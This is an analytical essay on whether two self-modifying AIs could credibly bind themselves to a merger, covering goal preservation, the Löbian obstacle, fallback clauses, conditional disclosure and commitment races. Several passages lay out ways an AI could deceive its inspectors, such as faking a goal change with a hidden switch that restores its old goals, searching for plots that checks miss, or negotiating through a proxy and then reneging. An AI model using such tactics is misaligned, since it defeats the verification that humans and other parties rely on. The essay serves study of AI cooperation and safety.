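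This holds only if B can't tell in advance whether its plot will succeed. B knows much more about itself than A does, and can search for a plot that A's methods will miss. If it finds one, m is close to 1 for that plot, however well A's inspections work on average. This makes it hard to check whether the 29% limit is met.

### Why some pairs could merge and others could not

Leskelä expects the ability to make credible commitments to vary between pairs of AIs. Two AIs with similar designs may understand each other easily but be baffled by a third. Location, shared history, motives and differences in competence would also matter. A much more capable AI might be able to hide its intentions from a weaker one, even if the weaker one could hide nothing from it.

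The differences could help AIs that don't trust each other directly. Suppose A and B are too different to read each other, but a third AI, C, shares many modules with A and has a long history with B. C could vouch for each of them to the other. Leskelä describes networks of trust built from such links, which might require far fewer resources than a powerful central arbitrator. A and B would have to consider whether C had made a private deal with one of them.

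Reputation could supply some of the trust, since an AI that breaks one agreement may find it harder to make others. Leskelä considers reputation unreliable among AIs that plan far ahead. An AI that intends to cheat when the stakes are highest has every reason to be honest until then, and few agreements have higher stakes than a merger. One reader objected that if everyone discounted honesty in small matters, fewer cheats would bother with it, and such honesty would become better evidence of trustworthiness again.

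Leskelä concludes that because verification takes so much work, methods that require cooperation between the parties may support agreements better than they support extortion. Both sides of a merger want it to succeed, so they will help each other check. The target of a threat has no such interest and can refuse to examine the proof that the threat is serious. Simple automatic weapons are an exception, because a target can understand them without help.

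The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued against the prospect of AIs suddenly merging into one agent, on the grounds that coordination comes in degrees. He thinks that AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but that this ability will grow gradually and won't follow automatically from intelligence. If so, power would concentrate gradually too, and people could notice the harm and respond before it became extreme. Unlike Dai, he also expects laws and compromise to remain useful to AIs with different values, because even the powerful usually find working within a legal system less wasteful than war.

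A critic replied that gradual progress could still end with AIs acting as a single agent. The example suggests another problem with Barnett's argument. If better inspection methods slowly reduced h from 60% to 30%, A would refuse to merge the whole time, and an observer would see no change. A further small improvement would then make merging the better choice. Across many pairs of AIs with different risks and limits, the mergers might be spread over years, as Barnett expects. But if many AIs adopted the same improved method at once, the mergers could happen close together.

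## Whether a self-imposed commitment can be undone

Suppose A has inspected B thoroughly and correctly concluded that B has rewritten itself to complete the merger. Because B could rewrite itself once, it may be able to undo the change as soon as A has handed over its resources. Whether B would do this depends on how it bound itself.

### Three ways to bind oneself

B could add a rule to its program that forbids attacking A, without changing its goals. Before the handover, B would give up at most 10 units to adopt the rule, because the merger gives it 42 and war gives it 32. After the handover, an attack would still be worth 56 to B and the merger only 42, so B would give up as much as 14 units to get around the rule, which is more than it would have given up to adopt it. It might delete the rule, build a second machine without it, or find a hostile act that the rule's definition of "attack"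 doesn't cover.

B could instead change its goals. Suppose it adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 20 units if B, or any later version of B, breaks the agreement. This lowers the value of an attack from 56 to 36, which is less than the 42 B gets from the merger. Deleting the term before attacking doesn't help, because B would judge the deletion by its current goals, which count the later attack as a breach. But if the term penalised only breaches that B commits while the term is in force, B could delete it, attack, and get the full 56.

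The last option is for B to give up the physical power to rewrite itself. It could store its program in memory that it can't alter, or give A the only equipment that can alter it. B would still want to attack, so the lock holds only if getting round it would use up more than 14 units. If B could use its stronger position to demand 76 units, getting round the lock would have to use up more than 34.

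Joint construction combines a lock with new goals. The old B shuts down, and the successor never had B's goals, so it has no earlier goals to return to. The objection that a self-imposed commitment can be undone is much stronger against an AI that has only added a rule.

### Keeping a plan without a lock

Philosophers have long debated whether a rational person can carry out a plan after the reason for it has gone. In 1983 Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire can detect intentions and pays in the morning, and the person keeps the money whether or not they drink. By the afternoon, drinking would only make them ill, and they can foresee this at midnight. Kavka concluded that they can't form the intention, because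 people can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do.

An unmodified B has the same difficulty. It wants A to detect a sincere intention to complete the merger, but it knows that it will have no reason to complete the merger after the handover.

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would become a "constrained maximiser", which cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating. Such agents do better than habitual cheats if others can tell the two apart often enough. For B, that means A must read it correctly at least 71% of the time.

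Critics replied that a disposition can be worth having and still produce irrational acts. Gauthier later proposed a test for the acts themselves, under which an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than never having made it. B passes because it gets 42 by completing the merger and would have got 32 without the promise. The person who drinks the toxin also passes, because gaining $1 million and being ill for a day is better than neither.

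Threats often fail Gauthier's test. Suppose A could have had 58 but threatens war unless it gets 65, and B refuses. Carrying out the threat would give A 48, which is less than the 58 it could have had without threatening, so A should back down. Agents that followed the test could therefore make believable promises but would struggle to extort each other.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares two kinds of planner. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan that it will carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan overall and carries it out. A sophisticated B foresees that it would attack, so it gets 32 unless it can find a lock that reduces its payoff by less than 10. A resolute B gets 42 and needs no lock. McClennen used gains like this to argue for resolute choice.

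Many philosophers think that a resolute chooser ignores the reasons it has when the time comes to act. As with the dispute over decision theories, this may matter little for an AI that can rewrite itself, since a sophisticated B would choose to become resolute before it met A. Its goals would stay the same, but it would no longer treat the extra 14 units as a reason to attack, so it would not look for a way out. An updateless agent would not want to undo its policy either. Whether B would undo its commitment depends on whether the change reaches the part of B that decides on further changes, and a rule added on top of the old decision process does not reach that part.

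### Would B want its old goals back?

The main reason to expect a change of goals to last comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that most advanced AIs would try to preserve their goals. An AI can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already has. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, if B came to value its agreement with A, it would refuse to go back to its old goals because they would lead it to break the agreement.

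Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. It also cites a result by Jürgen Schmidhuber about an AI that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Such an AI will change its goals only if it can prove that the change is useful by its present goals. This explains why B would bind itself, since its old goals favour becoming trustworthy, and why it would stay bound, since its new goals give it no reason to change back.

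The argument does not hold for every possible AI. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour and judges the results by its present goals. They describe a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. The AI would type the command if it judged the future by whatever goals it would have then. If B worked this way, it might swap its promise for something easier. If B failed to anticipate the effects of modifying itself, it might accidentally delete the promise while trying to make its program faster.

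*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that agents that learn which actions bring reward without modelling the world don't evaluate future scenarios by their current goals. It also notes that Q-learning, a widely used method, doesn't account for how modifying the agent would affect its later actions. So A can't assume that B will preserve its goals, and has to check this too.

Even an AI that protects its goals may change them under pressure. Omohundro's examples include a defeated AI that accepts new goals to avoid destruction, if those goals preserve part of its old ones, and a very poor AI that adopts the goal of promoting a marketer's products in return for payment.

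Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider when an AI would choose to change its goals to influence others. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases:

- The AI expects the change to serve its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goals.

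B meets all three if A can read it. But Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would do even better by persuading others that it had changed when it had not. B could do this by making a real change that doesn't last, for example by hiding a program near its own code to restore its old goals after the handover.

The switch would have to work against the new B's will, and B might not even remember planting it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect AIs that have changed their goals to use resources looking for such traps. The new B's search would help A, because the new B knows its own hardware better than A does and has as much reason as A does to find the switch. But searching reduces the merger's value, and neither AI can be sure that it has found everything.

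The ability to change goals also affects reputation. An AI that has cheated one partner can rewrite itself to win the trust of the next, so it has less to lose by cheating. But if everyone knows that an AI could make itself trustworthy, its refusal to do so would suggest that it plans to cheat.

### Keeping a promise through upgrades

B may intend to keep its goals and still lose them when it improves itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has much the same reason to fear an improved successor as people have to fear advanced AI. An AI rewarded for making paperclips may have learned to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would consider it a failure.

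The original AI could not easily copy its real goals into the successor, because those goals are spread across billions of parameters that it may not understand. Even an exact copy might become a rival if each wanted to carry out the task itself.

Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, adds that a successor with different goals would want to keep them. An AI that preserves its goals protects whatever goals it has at the time, including ones it acquired by mistake. If an upgrade damaged B's promise, the upgraded B would not want to repair it.

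Small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade carries a 1% risk of destroying B's promise, the total risk passes A's limit of about 29% at the 35th upgrade. B could avoid this by not upgrading until the merger is complete, so the problem is more serious for AIs that remain separate and rely on a treaty. The joint successor will also want to improve itself, but so would the winner of a war, so the risk from upgrading counts against merging only if a combined goal is harder to preserve than a single one.

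Some upgrades should be fairly safe. An AI with a simple, explicit goal could copy that goal exactly, and running the same program on faster hardware changes less than training a new program. But Salib thinks a large increase in speed alone could shift an AI's priorities, because different ways of solving problems would become worthwhile.

### Trusting a stronger successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies the problem of upgrades mathematically. A tiling agent approves building successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the paper's basic setup, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal or does no harm. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

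The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent can't check every future action itself, because a more intelligent successor will think of actions that the agent would not.
2. It therefore needs to prove a general statement: if the successor proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. The successor uses the agent's own axioms, so this amounts to proving that the agent's own proofs are reliable.
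4. Löb's theorem rules this out, except for statements that the agent can already prove.
5. The agent therefore can't approve the successor in this way, even though the two reason identically.

Under the Löbian obstacle, an agent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound cannot approve a successor that uses the same axioms. The agent could approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

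Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares an agent creating a successor to an employer who has to trust an employee. The original agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will be much more intelligent than the original.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways round the obstacle. In one, the axioms mention a number k without fixing its size. Each agent can trust its successor as long as k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. k can start at any number, so the chain of successors can be as long as anyone likes. But it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent. Another solution leads the agent to believe that the usual axioms of mathematics contradict each other. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that they have only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

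Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions a more cautious approach: restricting which parts of its own code an AI may rewrite. B could store its promise in a protected part, but it could not then improve that part.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, which Slepnev wrote with this obstacle in mind, suggests that the reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate might also help an AI trust its successor. A reader pointed out that an AI building its own successor, unlike one dealing with a rival, knows that the code is genuine and can test the successor in a simulated world. B may therefore have good reason to trust its next version while A, looking from outside, does not.

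Researchers disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic, and that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities. But the obstacle also arises for agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory use, become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It offers two logics that avoid this.

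*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids the obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. It first considers an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how its program works, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is easy to prove but shows little about trust, because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to rely on a later self.

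A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up. Demski and colleagues can prove the same result for such an agent only if they assume that each modification changes the agent's response to just one situation, and that the agent knows how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this to knowing how good a chess move will be before finding it. They present their results as preliminary sketches.

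Two gaps matter for a merger. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, in which case even a small bribe might persuade it to do so. The assumption that results don't depend on the agent's program also excludes cases where a third party would pay B to change its code.

B could test each proposed upgrade instead of proving things about successors in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an upgrade that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A check that uses randomness and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

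As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out a cautious check that rejects some good upgrades. But B has to base its decision on something it can measure in limited time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades in which each scores higher than the last on a limited test but actually performs worse, so B could pass every test and still become unable to keep its promise.

### Changing the deal by consent

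A and B might both want to change their agreement, for example if they discover a division of labour that would give each of them more. This is easy before the handover, because their programs can accept new terms that A and B have both approved.

Consent is less reliable during the handover. If B's binding covers everything B could threaten, A can refuse to renegotiate and still get 58. But if B can delay the merger indefinitely while A is weak, A may agree to much less. A safer rule would allow a change only if it gave each side at least as much as the original deal.

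Once A and B have shut down, only their successor can consent. Miller and colleagues illustrate the danger with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has consented to both changes and now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

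Miller and colleagues think the AI should have protected itself at the first change by requiring any later change to also serve its original goal. But its partner may not trust an AI whose old goals still influence what it becomes. A and B could reduce this problem by having their successor accept a change only if accepting would serve both A's and B's original goals better than refusing. In some cases, this rule would force the successor into a war that a more flexible one would have avoided.

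If many AIs are competing to survive, the pressure to keep changing goals could be much stronger. Miller and colleagues suggest that each AI could gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally. Eventually the survivors might keep almost nothing of their original goals. They could agree to limit such changes, but an AI might secretly break the agreement in a way that only one neighbour could observe, so the ability to rewrite goals becomes "a means of both trusting and betraying each other".

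### When the commitment is a mistake

A binding that nobody can undo will also hold if the agreement turns out to be bad. B might learn that it had greatly overestimated A's strength, or the agreed program might contain an error. New possibilities that neither side had considered might also emerge.

Commitments that are too broad are also risky. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI known to be incapable of lying will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and the AI loses the castle half the time. An AI known to lie always has its fields raided, which may be better on average. So B would probably do better to bind itself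 to this particular agreement than to become honest in general.

A and B could include an exit clause that returns their resources if something goes wrong. Suppose the program has a 5% chance of an error that would leave A with nothing. If the clause put both sides back where they started, A could expect 48 units from a war, so the clause would be worth 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 units to A. But B might abuse it, and each extra percentage point of betrayal risk lowers A's expected payoff by 0.34 units. The clause is therefore worth including only if it raises that risk by less than about 7 percentage points.

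After A and B have shut down, an exit clause can help only if they have stored copies of themselves. But a stored copy of B is one of the things A most needs to rule out.

Changing goals makes mistakes especially hard to correct. An AI that has only added a rule to its program can still recognise that the rule is working badly, because its old goals are intact. If B made a mistake in writing its new goals, it would judge any correction by those goals and would probably resist it.

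## Whether the act of binding opens a window of its own

An irreversible commitment doesn't help if neither AI is willing to make it first. Suppose B binds itself first, rewriting its code so that it must hand over its resources. A, which is not yet bound, can take them and keep its own. In that case, binding is another risky step with its own defection window.

### Who goes first?

A commenter raised this objection in 2009, in reply to Dai's post on joint construction. The commenter imagined A and B rebuilding themselves under each other's supervision as new machines called A+ and B+. A+ should not give up anything that A valued until B+ exists and B can no longer back out, and B+ should be equally careful. Both would be safe if authority could pass from A to A+ and from B to B+ in a single step that could not stop halfway. The commenter saw no way to do this, so one AI would have to go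 first. Another reader compared the problem to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

Cryptographers call this the problem of fair exchange. If two parties trade by sending messages, one of them has to send the last message, and by then that party may already have what it wanted. No procedure can guarantee fairness without a third party that both sides trust.

In 2017 a critic found a similar gap in the last of Slepnev's four steps. If both AIs are supposed to shut down at the same moment, each may gain by staying on. Slepnev replied that AIs could devise a very secure process and that people didn't have to design it for them. The order of his steps provides a better answer, because the AIs shut down only after their successor has all their resources. If one stays on, it has nothing to fight with, and the successor can switch it off. So the AIs don't need to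 shut down simultaneously, and the dangerous step is the transfer of resources.

### The fallback clause

Dai answered the 2009 objection by considering the moment when the joint machine exists but neither AI has transferred anything. Neither has a reason to hold back if the machine's program ensures that transferring can't leave it worse off. Dai suggested a fallback clause under which, if only one AI transfers, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have. The machine carries out the agreement only if both transfer.

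| | B transfers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | The machine carries out the deal: A 58, B 42 | The machine fights for A: A 48, B 32 |
| A holds back | The machine fights for B: A 48, B 32 | A and B fight: A 48, B 32 |

As long as the machine keeps A's 60% odds, B does better by transferring. A can safely go first, because at worst it fights the war it would have fought anyway.

The clause avoids the problem of fair exchange because the machine serves as the trusted third party, and A and B build it before either has given anything up. The commenter replied that this had been the point all along, and that each AI's new version must be almost identical to the old one except for a protocol for keeping agreements.

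The clause can fail if the machine fights worse than A would have. B will attack if attacking is worth more than 42 to it, which happens if the handover lowers A's odds of winning below 47.5%, since 80 × (1 − 0.475) = 42. A's odds can therefore fall by up to 12.5 percentage points before B has reason to attack. If they fell to 45%, B would get 44 by attacking, and A would be left with 36.

A and B could allow for a larger loss by agreeing in advance to give B more. They could also have B go first, in which case B's odds can fall from 40% to 27.5% before A would rather attack than accept 58. Only the first mover's losses matter, because the second mover's transfer completes the merger. So the AI whose resources are easier to move should go first.

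### What could weaken the first mover

One danger is delay. The machine can't immediately distinguish a B that is refusing to transfer from one that is merely slow, so the clause needs a deadline. Suppose B uses the time to arm itself, and A's odds fall by one point a day. Then the deadline can be at most 12 days. If an honest B would need three weeks to transfer everything, no deadline works on the original terms, because any deadline long enough for an honest B to finish would also give a treacherous B time to become strong enough to attack, and a shorter one would start a war with an honest B.

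A may also be unable to use its resources while moving them. Suppose A's odds of winning would drop from 60% to 40% if it moved everything at once, then recover when the machine was ready. B would attack during the drop and expect a payoff of 48. If A moved a tenth at a time and the drop was proportional to the amount being moved, A's odds would never fall below 58%, and B could expect only 33.6 from attacking.

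The 2009 commenter's argument that gradual transfers add little is right when each transfer causes a permanent loss. The argument is that if A can avoid risking any fraction of its resources, it can also transfer them all at once, and if it can't, it may still lose something to treachery. But small transfers do help against temporary weakness, because they limit how much is out of action at any one time.

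A less obvious danger is that inspecting the machine could reveal A's plans to B. To fight exactly as A would, the machine needs A's methods of fighting. B could learn these from the code, prepare a defence and then hold back its resources. A and B could each put their plans in an encrypted module that unlocks only if the other fails to transfer its resources. B could then check the lock without reading A's plans. But B wouldn't know what else the module contained, so the rest of the machine would have to prevent the module from doing anything while it was locked.

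Some assets can't be moved intact. The commenter mentioned privileges and obligations involving independent parties, but assumed that their terms would let them pass to a successor. Suppose an ally has promised to defend A but not the joint machine. If losing the alliance lowers A's odds by 15 points, to 45%, B attacks. A could ask the ally to extend its promise beforehand, but the ally might demand something in return or warn others about the merger.

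A also has to consider promises others have made to B. The commenter pointed out that A needs some reason to trust everyone who owes B allegiance. An ally that holds weapons for B might refuse to give them up, even if B wants it to.

The clause creates another temptation. Suppose B has transferred everything, but A tricks the machine into concluding that B has not. The machine then fights for A with the resources of both, and A gets all 100 units. A and B could prevent this by requiring the machine to return B's contributions before fighting for A. A would then expect 48 from the war it provoked, so it would do better to stay honest and get 58.

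### "Bound if and only if you are bound"

The commenter's A+ and B+ would each be bound only once the other existed. This is a conditional commitment, an idea much older than the debate about AI. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit to "a conditional choice".

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation involving AI systems, explains that unconditional commitments, such as taking an action that is hard to reverse, are the easiest to make but aren't enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional commitment can be enough. If A binds itself to hand over only to a B that is also bound, a treacherous B gets nothing to exploit.

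If both AIs use the same condition, however, the conditions are circular. "A is bound if B is bound, and B is bound if A is bound" is true whether both are bound or neither is. The usual solution in game theory is to make the condition depend on which commitment device (anything that fixes a player's moves in advance) the other player has chosen. A can then check whether B has submitted a particular program without first working out whether B is bound. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this solution has the same drawback as CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

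Two AIs can also avoid the circle if only one of them uses a condition:

1. A binds itself to hand over if B becomes bound to hand over.
2. B checks A's commitment and then binds itself unconditionally.
3. A's condition is now met, so both hand over.

A risks little in the first step, because its commitment has no effect unless B follows. B is safe in the second step, because A can no longer refuse. A has to go first, because if B bound itself unconditionally before A did, A could exploit it, as PrudentBot would. The trigger for A's commitment has to be something A can't pretend to have missed, such as a proof that A's new program is certain to check and accept.

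In this sequence, the regress stops at the first step. A doesn't need to promise in advance to take it, because taking it is already in A's interest. Suppose A uses 2 units of resources to rewrite itself. It then gets 56 if B follows and 46 if B does not, compared with 48 if it never tries. So A should go ahead if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to follow. If B also has to use 2 units, it gets 40 by following and 32 by refusing, so A has good reason to expect B to follow.

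Time still passes between checking a commitment and relying on it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that can change after inspection among the weaknesses of such schemes. B might confirm in the second step that A is bound, but A might then alter itself before the third. Joint construction has an advantage because A and B can both watch the machine continuously until it takes over.

A fixed order may be better than the simultaneous step that the commenter wanted. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies games in which one player has information, another has to act, and both can commit to making payments. When they commit simultaneously, they can end up in equilibria that are worse overall than any in the original game. They are guaranteed to avoid such losses if the receiver commits after seeing the sender's commitment. These games are very different from mergers,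 but they show that simultaneous commitments aren't necessarily safer.

The first AI to bind itself also has an advantage, because it can choose terms that leave the other barely better off than it would be in a war. Both may therefore rush to commit, even if neither has to fear betrayal.

*Boomerang*, a proposal written during an AI safety research programme, is meant to slow this contest down. Agents publish their commitments on a shared record with timestamps. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it until then. Before the delay ends, the maker submits an encrypted final decision. This decision can depend on another agent's commitment only if that commitment becomes binding earlier.

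Suppose one driver in a game of chicken commits to going straight, and one second later the other driver does too, not yet having heard about the first commitment. Normally they would crash, but under the proposal the second driver can submit the decision "if the first driver doesn't withdraw, I will", and swerve. A further rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if the later agent allows it. A would need this rule to make its handover depend on B's. The rule could bring back circular conditions, so the suggested remedy is that an agent who gives this permission loses some of its own freedom to set conditions.

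A critic objected that a commitment its maker can withdraw isn't a commitment. An agent that expected to be first would prefer to make an irrevocable commitment elsewhere. The proposal's author replied that the final decision is irrevocable, but conceded that getting everyone to use the shared record might take "a crazy amount of cooperation". A and B would have to build the record together and agree to use it before either had committed to anything. For two AIs with no outside authority, the proposal mostly moves the contest to an earlier stage.

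### Opening the code before there is a deal

Before A and B can rely on any of these commitments, they have to inspect each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Revealing code may also be dangerous, because the code that shows B what A intends could also show B how to defeat A.

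Suppose B reads A's code before they have agreed on terms and finds a weakness that lowers A's odds of winning from 60% to 45%. War is now worth 36 to A and 44 to B. If they split the saving of 20 equally, A gets 46 and B gets 54. A could have expected 48 from fighting at the start, so it refuses to open its code. A again does worse than fighting at the start if its odds fall below 47.5%, because its half of the saving can make up for a loss of only 10 units.

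A participant in the 2017 discussion took this problem further, arguing that if B has to show A its successor's code to prove that it is committed, B also reveals any secrets in that code. The two AIs would therefore need a neutral arbiter that already controlled all the relevant resources, which in effect means they would have to merge before they could negotiate a merger.

DiGiovanni and Clifton study this problem with a model of war. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the rival's weak point. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. If the rival lets in inspectors to prove that its army is strong, they will also discover the weak point. A strong rival may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

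In simpler cases, players may all reveal their strength simply because they can prove it. The strongest do so first, the next strongest follow to avoid being mistaken for weaker players, and so on. This fails in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example because the rival can't prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which each player reveals its secrets only to a player that has made a suitable commitment. In his earlier essay, Clifton gives the example of a country that reveals its military strength and a secret technology. In return, the other side commits not to exploit the technology and to settle the dispute by a lottery that reflects each side's true odds of winning a war.

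In the formal model, each player submits a device that controls both what it reveals and how it acts. If all the devices match an agreed set, they reveal the players' secrets to one another and carry out the deal. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player without revealing anything to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem for players with secrets. Such devices can sustain deals in which no player could be made better off without hurting another. In their war example, the strong country can prove its strength without making itself vulnerable.

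The theorem doesn't cover how the players first learn which devices they face. If A won't open its code until B is bound, and B can't prove that it is bound without opening its code, neither can start. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two remedies. An AI could keep its strategy and its secrets in separate modules and show only the strategy. Alternatively, A and B could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other fully and report only what their devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

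The box is a small version of joint construction. It never controls weapons or factories, and it needs to do much less than a successor would, so A and B could build and check it without showing each other their own code. They would still need hardware they both trusted.

A participant in another discussion suggested a way to establish some of that trust remotely. A sends B a program that takes 10 seconds to run on B's type of chip but would take at least 20 seconds in a simulation. If the correct response arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program is probably running directly on the chip. The program can then set up an encrypted connection with A. This method requires A to know exactly how the chip works, and it fails if B has secretly built a faster chip or tampered with the design.

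Even a perfect box can reveal too much if the AIs use it repeatedly. Suppose B proposes different terms each time and learns only whether A's copy accepts. If A accepts 49 units but rejects 47, B can infer that war is worth about 48 to A, which means A's odds of winning are about 60%. A and B could limit this by agreeing on a bargaining rule beforehand and running the box once.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that works with partners whose code doesn't match its own. Like other programs that simulate their partners, it sometimes cooperates without completing its checks, and when it does, it also reveals its secrets. A cheat can exploit this. If the probability of cooperating without completed checks is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 72, as in the example, their formula limits the average gain from cheating to about 1.5 units, but an AI can't take back a secret it has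 revealed.

Another participant proposed that AIs negotiate through specially built programs in a closed arena that reveals only the result. A critic replied that an AI could send a negotiator that didn't know the AI's real plans, win as many concessions as possible, and then break the deal. The proposer agreed that the arena would be pointless unless everyone expected the AIs to honor the result. So a box or arena can protect A's secrets during negotiations, but A and B still need something like the fallback clause to enforce the result.

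### How much exposure a merger can survive

Losses from inspection, delay and transfer add up. Suppose inspection lowers A's odds by 5 points, waiting by 4, and the loss of an ally by 5. A could survive any two of these under the original terms, but all three would reduce its odds to 46%, and B would attack. Better terms for B could raise the amount A can lose before B attacks from 12.5 points to as much as 25. Losses that weaken both AIs equally may leave the odds unchanged, unless what they learn about each other favours whoever strikes first.

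The limit also depends on how destructive a war would be, because a bigger saving gives B more to lose by attacking. If A starts with 60% odds and they split the saving equally, the limits are as follows:

| Units a war would destroy | Largest fall in A's odds that the deal can survive |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 12.5 points |
| 40 | 33 points |

So the fallback clause is least reliable for AIs that could fight a short war with little damage.

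A doesn't have to be sure that its losses will stay within the limit. Suppose the handover might lower its odds to 40%, in which case B attacks and A expects 32. Otherwise B completes the merger and A gets 58. A should go ahead as long as the risk of an attack is below about 38%. In the original example, where betrayal left A with only 24, the threshold was about 29%. A clause that fails to prevent an attack can still make A more willing to go first by making the attack less damaging.

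The clause can't help if A and B have no safe way to get to the point of building the machine. Each needs equipment it can check without exposing itself, such as a simple box made from parts that both understand. If every check would reveal a decisive weakness, one AI still has to expose itself first, and the defection window has only moved from the handover to the inspection.

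## Whether updateless agents would agree on what to commit to

The fallback clause, like the other devices for binding A and B, enforces terms they have already agreed on, so updateless agents still have to find those terms. Many divisions are better than war for both sides, so an updateless A might adopt a policy of accepting no less than 67, and an updateless B a policy of accepting no less than 51. Because both would keep to their policies, they would go to war. Slepnev's claim that superintelligences with the correct decision theory would merge at once assumes that their policies would be compatible.

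### The race to commit first

Suppose A and B can each either accept an equal split of the saving or insist on almost all of it.

| | B accommodates | B insists on 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A accommodates | A 58, B 42 | A 49, B 51 |
| A insists on 67 | A 67, B 33 | A 48, B 32 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each AI does best if it insists and the other gives way, but an AI that is sure the other will insist does slightly better by giving way than by fighting. So an AI that visibly binds itself first can take almost the whole saving.

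*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can trap any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat. Each therefore wants to bind itself early, when it still knows little about the other. If both do so, neither can back down, like two drivers playing chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

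In the table, A gains 9 units by insisting if B accommodates and loses only 1 if B insists too. A therefore does better to insist unless it thinks B is more than 90% likely to insist, and the same is true for B. If each puts the chance at 50%, both bind themselves and fight. Milder demands would be less dangerous. If A demanded 63 and B demanded 47, A would gain 5 units by insisting if B accommodated and lose 5 if B insisted, so it would insist only if it thought B was less than 50% likely to do the same.

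Kokotajlo stresses that who commits "first" depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose B works out on Monday that A will bind itself to 67 on Friday. B then has reason to settle for 33 straight away, so A wins the race even though it acts later. But if B binds itself to 51 on Monday and A doesn't find out until it has bound itself on Friday, B gains nothing by committing earlier.

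Thinking before committing is risky for agents that can predict each other. If A studies B, it may discover that B will never back down, which gives A a reason to give way. A might therefore prefer to bind itself before studying B. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making a set of commitments all at once, and an agent with limited computing power has to decide how long to think before doing so.

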